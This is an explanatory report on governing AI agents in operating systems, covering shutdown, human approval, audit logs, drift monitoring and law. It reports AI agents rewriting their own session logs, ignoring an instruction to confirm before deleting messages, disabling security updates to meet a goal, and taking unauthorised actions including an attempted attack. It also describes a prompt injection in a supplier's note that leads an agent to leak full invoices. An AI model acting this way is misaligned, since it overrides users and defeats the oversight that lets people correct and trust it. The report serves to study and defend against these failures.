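A trial is less useful against a fault that appears only on a certain date or with an unusual input. Somebody also has to notice the damage, and that may take longer than the trial lasts if the agent deletes files that people rarely open. Staged release on users' machines doesn't help if the provider replaces the model behind an online service for everyone at once.

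### Stopping an agent

Official guidance advises organisations to keep a way to shut agents down, but a stop command doesn't always end the work. Li and colleagues tested this on three coding agents, with five runs each. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running because the task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the process rather than the process itself. Codex CLI stopped its task by sending an interrupt to the terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

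The false report in Claude Code came from the agent runtime, so a more truthful model would not have prevented it. A reliable stop control should stop the process and everything it has started, then check that they have ended. Linux can do this by placing them all in one control group and killing the group. The control should also work without the agent's cooperation, as the key combination for sched_ext does.

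Even then, killing every local process may not stop everything the agent started. Sharma and Shah note that an agent may still have requests in progress elsewhere, or may have passed on access tokens that other programs can use. They propose fixed clean-up rules, under which the system cancels those requests, revokes the tokens, closes the agent's sessions and writes a final record. If the system can't cancel a request, such as a payment that a bank has already received, it should record what somebody needs to do about it. The clean-up should also cover scheduled jobs, since one survived when Li and colleagues resumed a Claude Code session, although it did not run during the test.

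Stopping an agent can also cause an outage. On a machine built like AgentOS, turning off the agent layer would leave the user with a working kernel and no practical way to use it. The designers would have to keep a conventional desktop available and test it regularly, because a fallback that nobody uses may fail when someone needs it, as GitLab's backups did. They would also need to plan for other programs that depend on the agent. Photo organising can be paused, but a payroll system needs another way to pay people on time.

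When many machines share a faulty model, turning off every agent that uses it could prevent further damage, but all the services that depend on those agents would lose them at once. Restarting the agents together could overload the services they call, much as reconnecting servers prolonged the AWS outage. Operators can reduce this risk by restarting the agents in small groups.

An administrator who knows that a shutdown will interrupt payroll may wait for more evidence while the agent continues to act. In sched_ext, nobody has to make that choice in the moment because the time limit is set in advance. For an agent that manages files or accounts, an organisation could decide beforehand which events, such as an attempt to disable backups, trigger a shutdown. A person will still have to judge the cases that no rule covers.

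## What do human approval and audit records add?

Fixed rules aren't enough to determine whether every deletion or email is what the user wanted, so most agent products leave some of those decisions to a person. Human approval can stop a harmful action that the rules allow. An audit record can show afterwards what the agent did, which helps people repair the damage and prevent a repeat.

### When a person can intervene

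A person can step in before a task, before a single action, during a run or after it. In the workspace example, the user could read the agent's plan and exclude the folder that holds her contracts. She could also approve each deletion, interrupt the agent when she sees something wrong, or check the list of deleted files at the end. Reading a plan takes little time, but the plan may not name the files. Interrupting can't undo earlier deletions, and a check at the end helps only if a copy of the files exists.

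People seem to question plans more than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. They may reject a plan because they would rather do the work differently, so the gap doesn't show that reading plans catches more dangerous actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

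As with other rules, an instruction in the prompt isn't enough to make an agent pause for approval, so the agent runtime has to enforce the pause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

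### How many requests one supervisor can check

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and asks its user to approve 20 of them. That is manageable for one user, but a supervisor with 50 such agents gets 1,000 requests a day, or one every 29 seconds over eight hours.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how long approval decisions take. The median was 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, which briefly describes the action, and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. At those speeds, a supervisor answering 1,000 prompts a day would need about 4.5 hours with conventional prompts and nearly 11 hours with logs.

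Coding agents can ask for approval far more often. In Zhao's benchmark, an agent that needed permission for every change asked on 57% of its tool calls. At that rate, the agent in this example would make about 115 requests a day. Approving harmless commands in advance lowered the share only to 45%.

### How people respond to requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate could be reasonable. To test whether people notice a dangerous request, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

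These are a developer's own figures, which it published to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose.

Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Approving one of the seven wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some people may have welcomed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

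Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are on the approved list, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

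The volunteers approved 55.0% of harmful requests with the conventional prompt and 43.3% when it also gave the exact details of the action. They approved 32.5% with the user's original restriction and a full log, and 24.2% with a summary that linked the earlier steps to the consequence. The log and the summary contained the same facts, and each group had only 20 people, so the difference between those two could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the summary.

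| Study | Harmful or unrequested actions | Time per request | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | Not reported | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 8 seconds (mean) | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 16.3 seconds (median) | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 6 of 12 | 33.2 seconds (median) | 75.8% |

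People refused more when bad requests were common. Bad requests are rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's result may be the closest to real work, although the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

Users tend to overrate their own checking. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had approved everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but its effects depend on what the script contains.

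*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rose and scrutiny fell among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, though some of them may have had good reason to trust the agents more. To test an organisation's own reviewers, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting incorrect requests and checking whether the reviewers notice them. The system blocks these requests before they take effect.

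### Every action, or only the serious ones?

Asking less often helps if people then check more carefully. Let s be the share of harmful actions that the system sends to a person, and c the share of those that the person refuses. Approval then stops this share of all harmful actions:

s × c

If the system asks for approval of every action, the share of harmful actions it sends to a reviewer (s) is 1, but the share of those that the reviewer catches (c) may fall to the 5% that Anthropic measured after 50 requests. If the system asks rarely enough to keep c at 17%, it stops more harm than asking every time, as long as it sends at least 30% of harmful actions for approval (0.05 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.29).

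If one action in 200 is irreversible or affects other people, the supervisor of 50 agents would get 50 requests a day instead of 1,000. Spending five minutes on each would take a little over four hours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes are damaging, such as resetting systems and deleting critical records.

Yan's results only partly support this approach. In a second group, a model chose which actions to ask about. It picked 10 of the 18, including all seven unrequested ones, and participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the people who reviewed everything. A third group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and mostly chose to decide each time. They received about 11 requests each and blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. Fewer requests didn't make people more careful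 here, though even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

Aegis OS, which asks for approval only when an agent commits its changes, cut approval requests in Zhao's benchmark by 94%. A single approval then has to cover every change in the task, and the benchmark did not measure how many mistakes people caught.

Selective approval also depends on recognising which actions are serious. In the invoice example, sending a file to an auditor is serious only because of how the agent made the file.

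Automatic refusal can replace much of human review. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Human testers refused only six of the 116 it would have allowed. The testers were reviewing every request, so they might have caught more as a second check on a few difficult cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

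### What an audit record has to contain

An investigator who wants to know why a contract disappeared needs more than a list of commands.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | "Clean up my workspace", with the user's name and the time |
| The data that influenced the action | The folder listing, and a saved note that called the contents old drafts |
| The permission used | The account, the rule that allowed the deletion and any human approval |
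| The action | The deletion call, with the exact location of the file |
| The resulting state | The file is missing from the folder but present in the 9:00 snapshot |

The design by Hossain and colleagues records much of this for each tool call, including its exact arguments, observed effects and data sources. If an agent reads several files and writes a new one, the record lists all of them as sources, even if the agent copied text from only one. A reviewer can therefore see that the auditor's file came from the full invoices. In tests, the monitor that uses these records detected 89.2% of violations, so reviewers would get no warning about the rest.

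A record like this shows what the model had read, but not which part of it led to the deletion. The model's own explanation can't settle the question either. Investigators would need to run the agent many times with and without the misleading note to see whether it made a difference. Long runs also produce large, repetitive logs in which useful details are hard to find.

### Why the agent should not keep its own record

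In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own session records. Gemini CLI refused, but only because a filter rejected the type of command used, and nothing protected the record itself. When an agent can edit its record, a missing entry might mean that nothing happened or that the agent removed the evidence.

An agent can destroy evidence without intending to deceive anyone. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance advises organisations to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete them until a person approves it.

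An external append-only log is a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones. The runtime should send it each tool call as it happens, because a log based on the agent's own descriptions would include any false ones.

The log can also make tampering visible with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that calculates the next one. Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone who kept a separate copy of the latest one can detect the change. The method can't reveal an action that was never logged, such as one a remote service took on the agent's behalf.

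### Monitoring gradual changes in behaviour

An external log can also supply a monitor that looks for patterns across many actions. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can stay within its permissions while its behaviour becomes unsafe. Their method allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε, where B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

S(x) is an estimate of the agent's capacity to act correctly, based on its past behaviour. B(x) is an estimated upper limit on the risk that isn't visible in a single action, and ε is a safety margin.

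The term U(x) measures drift, by comparing the agent's recent mix of actions with a reference mix. Suppose its tool calls used to be 90% reads, 9% writes and 1% deletions, and are now 70%, 20% and 10%. One standard measure of the difference, the KL divergence, is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.09) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.21

It would be zero if the mix had not changed. SB(x) measures whether the system treats some groups of people differently from others. RG(x) covers sequences that look normal one step at a time, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same account.

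The system also combines its safety, fairness and stability margins into an index between −1 and 1. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values to predict when the index will reach zero. For example, if the index is 0.4 and falling by 0.02 per action, the system predicts that it will reach zero in 20 actions. An automatic controller can then tighten the limits or stop the agent, but it can't loosen the limits.

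Marín and Chaudhary call this prediction conservative, but it can come too late. The index is an average, and one limit can fail while the others keep the index above zero, so the design also checks each limit separately.

They argue that the method covers the failures described in *Agents of Chaos*, and they work through two scenarios mathematically. They leave measurement to later work, so nobody knows how many failures the monitor would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. In their example of repeated transfers, the index stays in its safe range, and a separate check on sequences blocks the last transfer. The drift measure would probably also miss the deletion of one contract, because a single deletion barely changes the mix of actions.

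### Who was in control?

Even a complete record doesn't settle who is responsible for a lost contract, because several parties could have prevented the loss.

| Party | What it controlled | How it could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the access she granted | Excluding the contracts folder |
| Operator, such as her employer | Company rules, approvals and backups | Requiring approval for deletions |
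| Agent developer | The runtime, tools and default settings | Moving files to a bin instead of deleting them |
| Model provider | The model's training and updates | Training the model to ask about unclear cases |

The record can show what each party did. Deciding who is responsible also requires judging what each could have foreseen, what it had promised and how easily it could have acted. Legal liability is a further question, and it varies by country.

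According to OpenAI, most users whose files GPT-5.6 deleted had turned on full access. But OpenAI had offered that setting and trained the model that issued the wrong commands.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused an error. They advise organisations to state in their policies who is responsible for agents' mistakes.

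Human approval can make responsibility look clearer than it is. If a supervisor answers 1,000 requests a day and approves a harmful one by mistake, the log will show the supervisor's name beside it. But the operator set the workload, and the agent's developer decided how much information each request included.

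## What do laws and official guidance require?

Most official guidance written specifically for AI agents is voluntary. The binding rules come mainly from broader laws on AI systems, software products, liability and data protection, which place duties on different parties. If an agent deletes a contract, an audit record can show what each party did beforehand, but the law determines which of them had a duty to prevent it.

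### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance on agents on 1 May 2026, together with cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance divides the risks into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker compromises one tool and approves payments through a purchasing agent |
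| Design and configuration | Developers make insecure choices during set-up | A support agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Links between agents and tools spread faults | Agents replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources |
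| Accountability | Nobody can trace a decision to its cause | Several agents approve a payment, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

One failure can belong to several categories. In the purchasing example, the agent has too much access, other agents trust whatever it produces, and the logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's identity.

Security teams already apply most of the recommended controls to people and ordinary programs. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, with least-privilege access that expires when the task ends. It should not be able to change its own privileges, and it should stop and ask a person when uncertain. Organisations should begin with limited access, extend it in stages and withdraw it after failures. The agencies want organisations to make these measures part of their existing security work rather than a separate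 discipline.

For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest that several agents give approval, and that a person also does so when the stakes are high. Agents that share a model also share some of its errors, so their agreement may add little protection.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the most restrictive advice, which is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out AgentOS, whose agents cannot work without broad access. But in the same document, they note that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, and describe how people should approve high-stakes actions. They seem to accept that some organisations will go further, and advise them to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives,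 including dropping a task that has little value.

It isn't always obvious whether a task such as "Clean up my workspace" is low-risk, so the guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether they are reversible.

### The UK's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 cases of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempted attack on an open-source project. It failed, and the researchers found no evidence of harm outside the test.

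The NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends a strong sandbox for higher-risk uses, with network connections blocked by default. When assessing the damage an agent could do, organisations should consider every key and logged-in session it can use. They should also name a person responsible for the agent's operation and be able to halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

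Outsiders also need to know whose agent has reached their systems. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC asks organisations to make their agents' activity easy to trace back to them. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position.

The NCSC is preparing formal guidance with partners to replace the August advice, but does not appear to have published a final version. In September it published a framework for deciding which cyber defence tasks to automate. The lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person instead of changing a system directly. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, called for more research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. Until that is possible, following the advice to confine agents to low-risk tasks will depend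 heavily on judgement.

None of this advice is legally binding, and the joint guidance carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. Ignoring the guidance could still have legal consequences, because customers can write the controls into contracts and a court might consider the guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

### The EU's rules and their dates

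The European Union has the most detailed binding rules, but they take effect at different times.

| Law | Who has to act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Model providers | From 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | From 11 September 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
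| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of AI systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | From 11 December 2027 |

The AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it logs events and people can oversee it. They must also make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

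These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products covered by their own EU safety laws.

### When is an agent high-risk?

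An agent that controls an operating system is not automatically high-risk. The most relevant high-risk category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, and the Commission interprets it narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must serve as a safety component, be used in running listed infrastructure, and be used by an organisation that a national government has designated a "critical entity". So the same agent could be high-risk at one company but not at another.

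Digital infrastructure here includes cloud computing, data centres and the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks of physical harm to people or damage to property. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre qualifies, but systems that manage support tickets, predict network load or optimise performance do not.

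Most work an agent does inside an operating system would fall outside this definition. Tuning a scheduler improves performance and deleting temporary files frees up space, but neither protects a building or a person. A monitor that only detects cyberattacks wouldn't count either, because the Act separates cybersecurity components from safety components.

The test also leaves out some of the faults most likely to spread. An agent doing the job of the automation behind the AWS outage would probably not have counted as high-risk under the draft, because its task would have been to maintain addresses, not to prevent physical harm.

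The draft may still change. The Commission opened it for consultation until 23 June 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some of the draft's examples are also hard to reconcile with its narrow test. It counts detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function when neglect could lead to physical harm, but excludes predictive maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines because other safeguards remain in place. It includes a translation tool for transport staff, although translation protects infrastructure only indirectly.

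According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system is also a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. This would cover far more agents, because it depends on the consequences of failure rather than the system's purpose. But the draft's section on critical infrastructure limits the category to systems that perform one of six safety functions. A court could decide that this is narrower than the Act allows.

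Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any purpose can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This is a problem for operating system vendors, who tend to present their agents as able to help with anything. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can also take on a provider's duties.

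Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to an agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "systemic risks" to mean cascading failures and attacks that move through several connected components. The AI Act instead uses the term for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could significantly affect the EU market or society, and could spread widely through the products built on those models.

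The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties might help to prevent a fault that many agents inherit from the same powerful model, but the legal definition of systemic risk would miss many of the failures that engineers call systemic. If a vendor put a small model on a million computers and then sent them all a faulty update, every machine could fail at once even if the model did not qualify as one with systemic risk. A powerful model can also qualify when nobody has connected it to an operating system.

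### Duties on the makers of operating systems

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products with digital elements, including software sold on its own, and lists operating systems as "important" products. Manufacturers can assess their own operating systems if they fully apply the relevant EU standards. Otherwise, an outside body must check them. Hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, belong to a stricter class that normally requires an outside check. The law exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer's agent for Linux might be exempt while a company's paid version is not.

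The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and several are directly relevant to agents. An operating system must have secure default settings, control access and protect stored data from changes the user has not authorised. It must record relevant activity, including access to data and changes to it. It must also limit the harm it does to services on other devices, which is one of the few requirements in EU law that directly address faults spreading between machines.

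The manufacturer must also take care when it adds components from other companies, including a model, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. If the model runs on the manufacturer's own servers and the product needs it for one of its functions, the law treats that remote service as part of the product. It is less clear whether the same applies when the manufacturer calls another company's model over the internet.

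The Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product causes harm, but it does not set rules for how manufacturers build software. The revised version expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence or the product obviously malfunctions in normal use.

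Under the directive, lost data can count as damage, but only if its owner did not use it for professional purposes. If an agent destroys someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim for the financial loss, but a lecturer who loses the notes for a paid course would have none. The directive compensates only individuals, so companies cannot claim.

### The United States, China and Singapore

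The United States has no general federal law on AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops standards, but private companies don't have to follow them unless a contract or law requires it. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. In February, it began an initiative on standards for agents, including how they identify themselves and obtain permission to act.

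Some states have binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An agent accidentally deleting a user's files would ordinarily fall well below that level.

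Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, matters more for everyday mistakes. Under it, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system, including an agent, cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it was not careless or that its system did not cause the damage.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been binding since August 2023 and deal mainly with the content that models generate. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations' internal use, so they would not govern a hospital's internal agent. China's Cybersecurity Law is more relevant to data deletion because it requires operators of critical information infrastructure to back up important systems and databases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese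 authorities updated in September 2025, covers a wider range of AI risks but is voluntary.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need. The framework is voluntary, but other laws still apply to organisations that use agents. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, for example, places duties on the owners of designated critical computer systems, including some in health care.

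### An agent deletes a hospital's schedule

Suppose that in March 2027 a clerk at a public hospital in the EU asks the agent built into her computer's operating system to free up disk space. The agent mistakes the live database of surgical appointments for an old copy and deletes it. The vendor built the agent around another company's model, and no attacker is involved. The hospital postpones operations for two days, and one patient's condition worsens as a result.

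| Party | Duties in March 2027 | Further duties from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| System vendor | Reporting severe security incidents, and possible liability to the patient | Secure design under the Cyber Resilience Act, and provider duties under the AI Act if the agent is high-risk |
| Model provider | Documentation for the vendor, extra duties if the model has systemic risk, and possible liability for a defective component | Cyber Resilience Act duties, if it sells the model as a software product |
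| Hospital | Protecting and restoring patient data, and reporting its loss | Deployer duties under the AI Act if the agent is high-risk |

**The hospital** has the clearest duties. Appointments linked to named patients are personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the hospital to protect them and be able to restore access to them promptly. Accidental destruction can count as a data breach, so the hospital may have to report the loss even if no attacker was involved. It must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put patients' rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the patients.

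The EU's NIS2 Directive on cyber security, which applies through national laws, also covers many hospitals. It requires them to manage backups, prepare for disasters and consider the security of their suppliers. A hospital that learns of a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If an agent on a clerk's computer deleted a live surgical database, investigators would probably want to know why it was able to and whether it could reach the backups too.

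**The system vendor** already has to report severe incidents that affect its product's security, but it is uncertain whether this deletion qualifies. The operating system failed to protect important data, which suggests it does. But its access controls worked as designed, and the clerk's account had permission to delete the database.

The same uncertainty would affect the vendor's design duties if the deletion happened in 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act would then require protection against changes the user had not authorised. The clerk authorised the agent to free up space but did not ask it to delete the appointments. Courts would have to decide whether a broad request authorises everything an agent does to carry it out.

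The hospital could not use the Product Liability Directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its schedule, because it is an organisation and used the data professionally. It would have to rely on national law or on its contract with the vendor, which may limit the vendor's liability. The patient could claim for the injury under the directive, but only if the product reached the market after 9 December 2026. If the hospital bought its computers earlier and the agent arrived in a later update, the patient might have to show that the update changed the system enough to make it a new product.

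The patient would also have to prove that the agent was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but nobody expects a probabilistic agent to be right every time. The patient could argue that the vendor should have designed the agent to move the database to a recoverable bin or ask for approval first. The vendor might reply that the hospital gave the agent too much access. If the agent was defective, the vendor could owe the patient full compensation even if the hospital was partly to blame, and could then try to recover some of it from the hospital.

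**The model provider** must give the vendor documentation of its model's capabilities and limits. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also track and report serious incidents, though it may not hear about this one unless the vendor tells it. The patient could sue the provider as the maker of a defective component, but it would be difficult to show that the model was defective, because the deletion might equally have come from the vendor's tools, the vendor's instructions to the model or a misleading file name on the hospital's server.

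The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply in March 2027. They might not apply in 2028 either, because ordinary appointment scheduling isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the hospital isn't running critical digital infrastructure. But emergency patient triage is on the list, so if the hospital reconfigured the agent to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on duties that would otherwise belong to the vendor.

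## How much control should be delegated, and what would limit system-wide failure?

The law can hold a hospital or vendor responsible for what an agent does, but it mostly lets them decide how much control to give it. Researchers, security agencies and privacy campaigners disagree about how hospitals and vendors should make that decision.

### Four positions

Liu and colleagues would rebuild the operating system around an agent layer. Their best argument is that leaving it as it is doesn't keep agents out, because people already run agents with full access on systems that can't distinguish a legitimate action from a hijacked one. It is less clear how to test whether the rebuilt system works. They propose to measure "intent alignment", the gap between what the user meant and what the agents did, and they accept that correctness then depends on the user and the context.

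Sharma and Shah would let agents propose changes and have fixed code accept or reject them. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, recommend much the same design in a survey of agents that run networks and computing services. The design's main attraction is that the model doesn't have to be right, and a company can replace the model without changing the code that protects its files. Steinder and Franke argue that Kubernetes, which runs programs across clusters of machines, succeeded by building on Linux's isolation and permissions instead of replacing them, and they think agent platforms should do the same.

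The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies would confine agents to low-risk tasks. The best reason for this caution comes from the survey by Bilal and colleagues, which found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings or act without supervision. Help Net Security's article about the survey, *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, describes read-only help as "useful and low-risk" and considers limited changes defensible if they are behind strong checks. It is sceptical of claims that agents can repair large systems by themselves.

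Sharma and Shah would keep agents out of the kernel altogether, leaving memory paging, low-level processor scheduling, drivers and file systems to the conventional operating system.

At the SXSW conference in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argued that an agent asked to book a concert and tell the user's friends would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages, with something close to administrator rights across the whole system. She said the processing would almost certainly happen on a remote server. Two months later, Signal began blocking Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots for later searching, from capturing its chats. Signal complained that Microsoft had left app makers no better way to opt out.

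This objection applies even to an agent that works perfectly. The agent still collects messages from people who never agreed to that, and encrypting a message in transit does little to protect it if the system at one end reads the screen. The objection also gives a reason to doubt that an agent is low-risk if it can only read.

### Scheduling, files and permissions

How much control an agent should have over a function depends on whether someone can detect, limit and reverse its errors, and on what the agent adds.

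**Processor scheduling** has the best-measured benefits. *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code write one scheduler with adjustable settings and a small fixed program that chooses among three of those settings every two seconds. No language model runs after that. Across six workloads, the scheduler averaged 2.75 times the Linux default's performance, compared with 2.27 times for the best single setting. So most of the agent's value came from writing code beforehand, and it needed no control over the running machine.

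Scheduling errors slow work down and are easy to reverse, but the kernel detects only the worst of them. In the same study, a setting that suited batch work slowed a database so much that the slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.4 seconds, up from 18 milliseconds. That delay is too short to trigger the kernel's 30-second watchdog.

*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) limits the agent even more tightly. The kernel checks a set of schedulers when it loads them, and the agent can then only select one by writing its number. When the researchers pointed the system at an empty slot, it fell back to default behaviour all 60,217 times. But the agent can still choose the wrong scheduler. With improved instructions, three small Qwen models always named an existing scheduler, but each gave the same answer whether the machine was busy or quiet, so each was right 20 times out of 40. Larger models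 might choose better, though more slowly.

In **file management**, an agent can judge whether a document is a draft or a signed contract, which fixed code can't do. Its errors are also harder to detect, since nothing alerts the user when a contract goes missing. A sandbox can limit these errors to one folder, and a snapshot can reverse them if the user notices in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that reversible actions within a budget run automatically, while a person reviews irreversible ones, such as payments and record deletions, in advance. A vendor can make many file operations reversible by having the agent's delete tool send files to a bin.

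**User permissions** are the worst candidate for delegation. An agent could do useful work such as finding unused accounts or explaining who can open a folder, but that needs only read access. Administrators can grant access quickly, so automating it saves less time. If an agent gives the wrong person access, code can restore the old permissions at once, but it can't undo what that person has already read. An agent that controls permissions may also be able to loosen its own limits. Tests of agents in this role seem scarce, so this judgement rests mostly on argument.

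| Position | Processor scheduling | File management | User permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild around an agent layer | Adds little that a pre-written scheduler can't | Most flexible, but relies on snapshots | Relies on a model to judge intent, and leaks are permanent |
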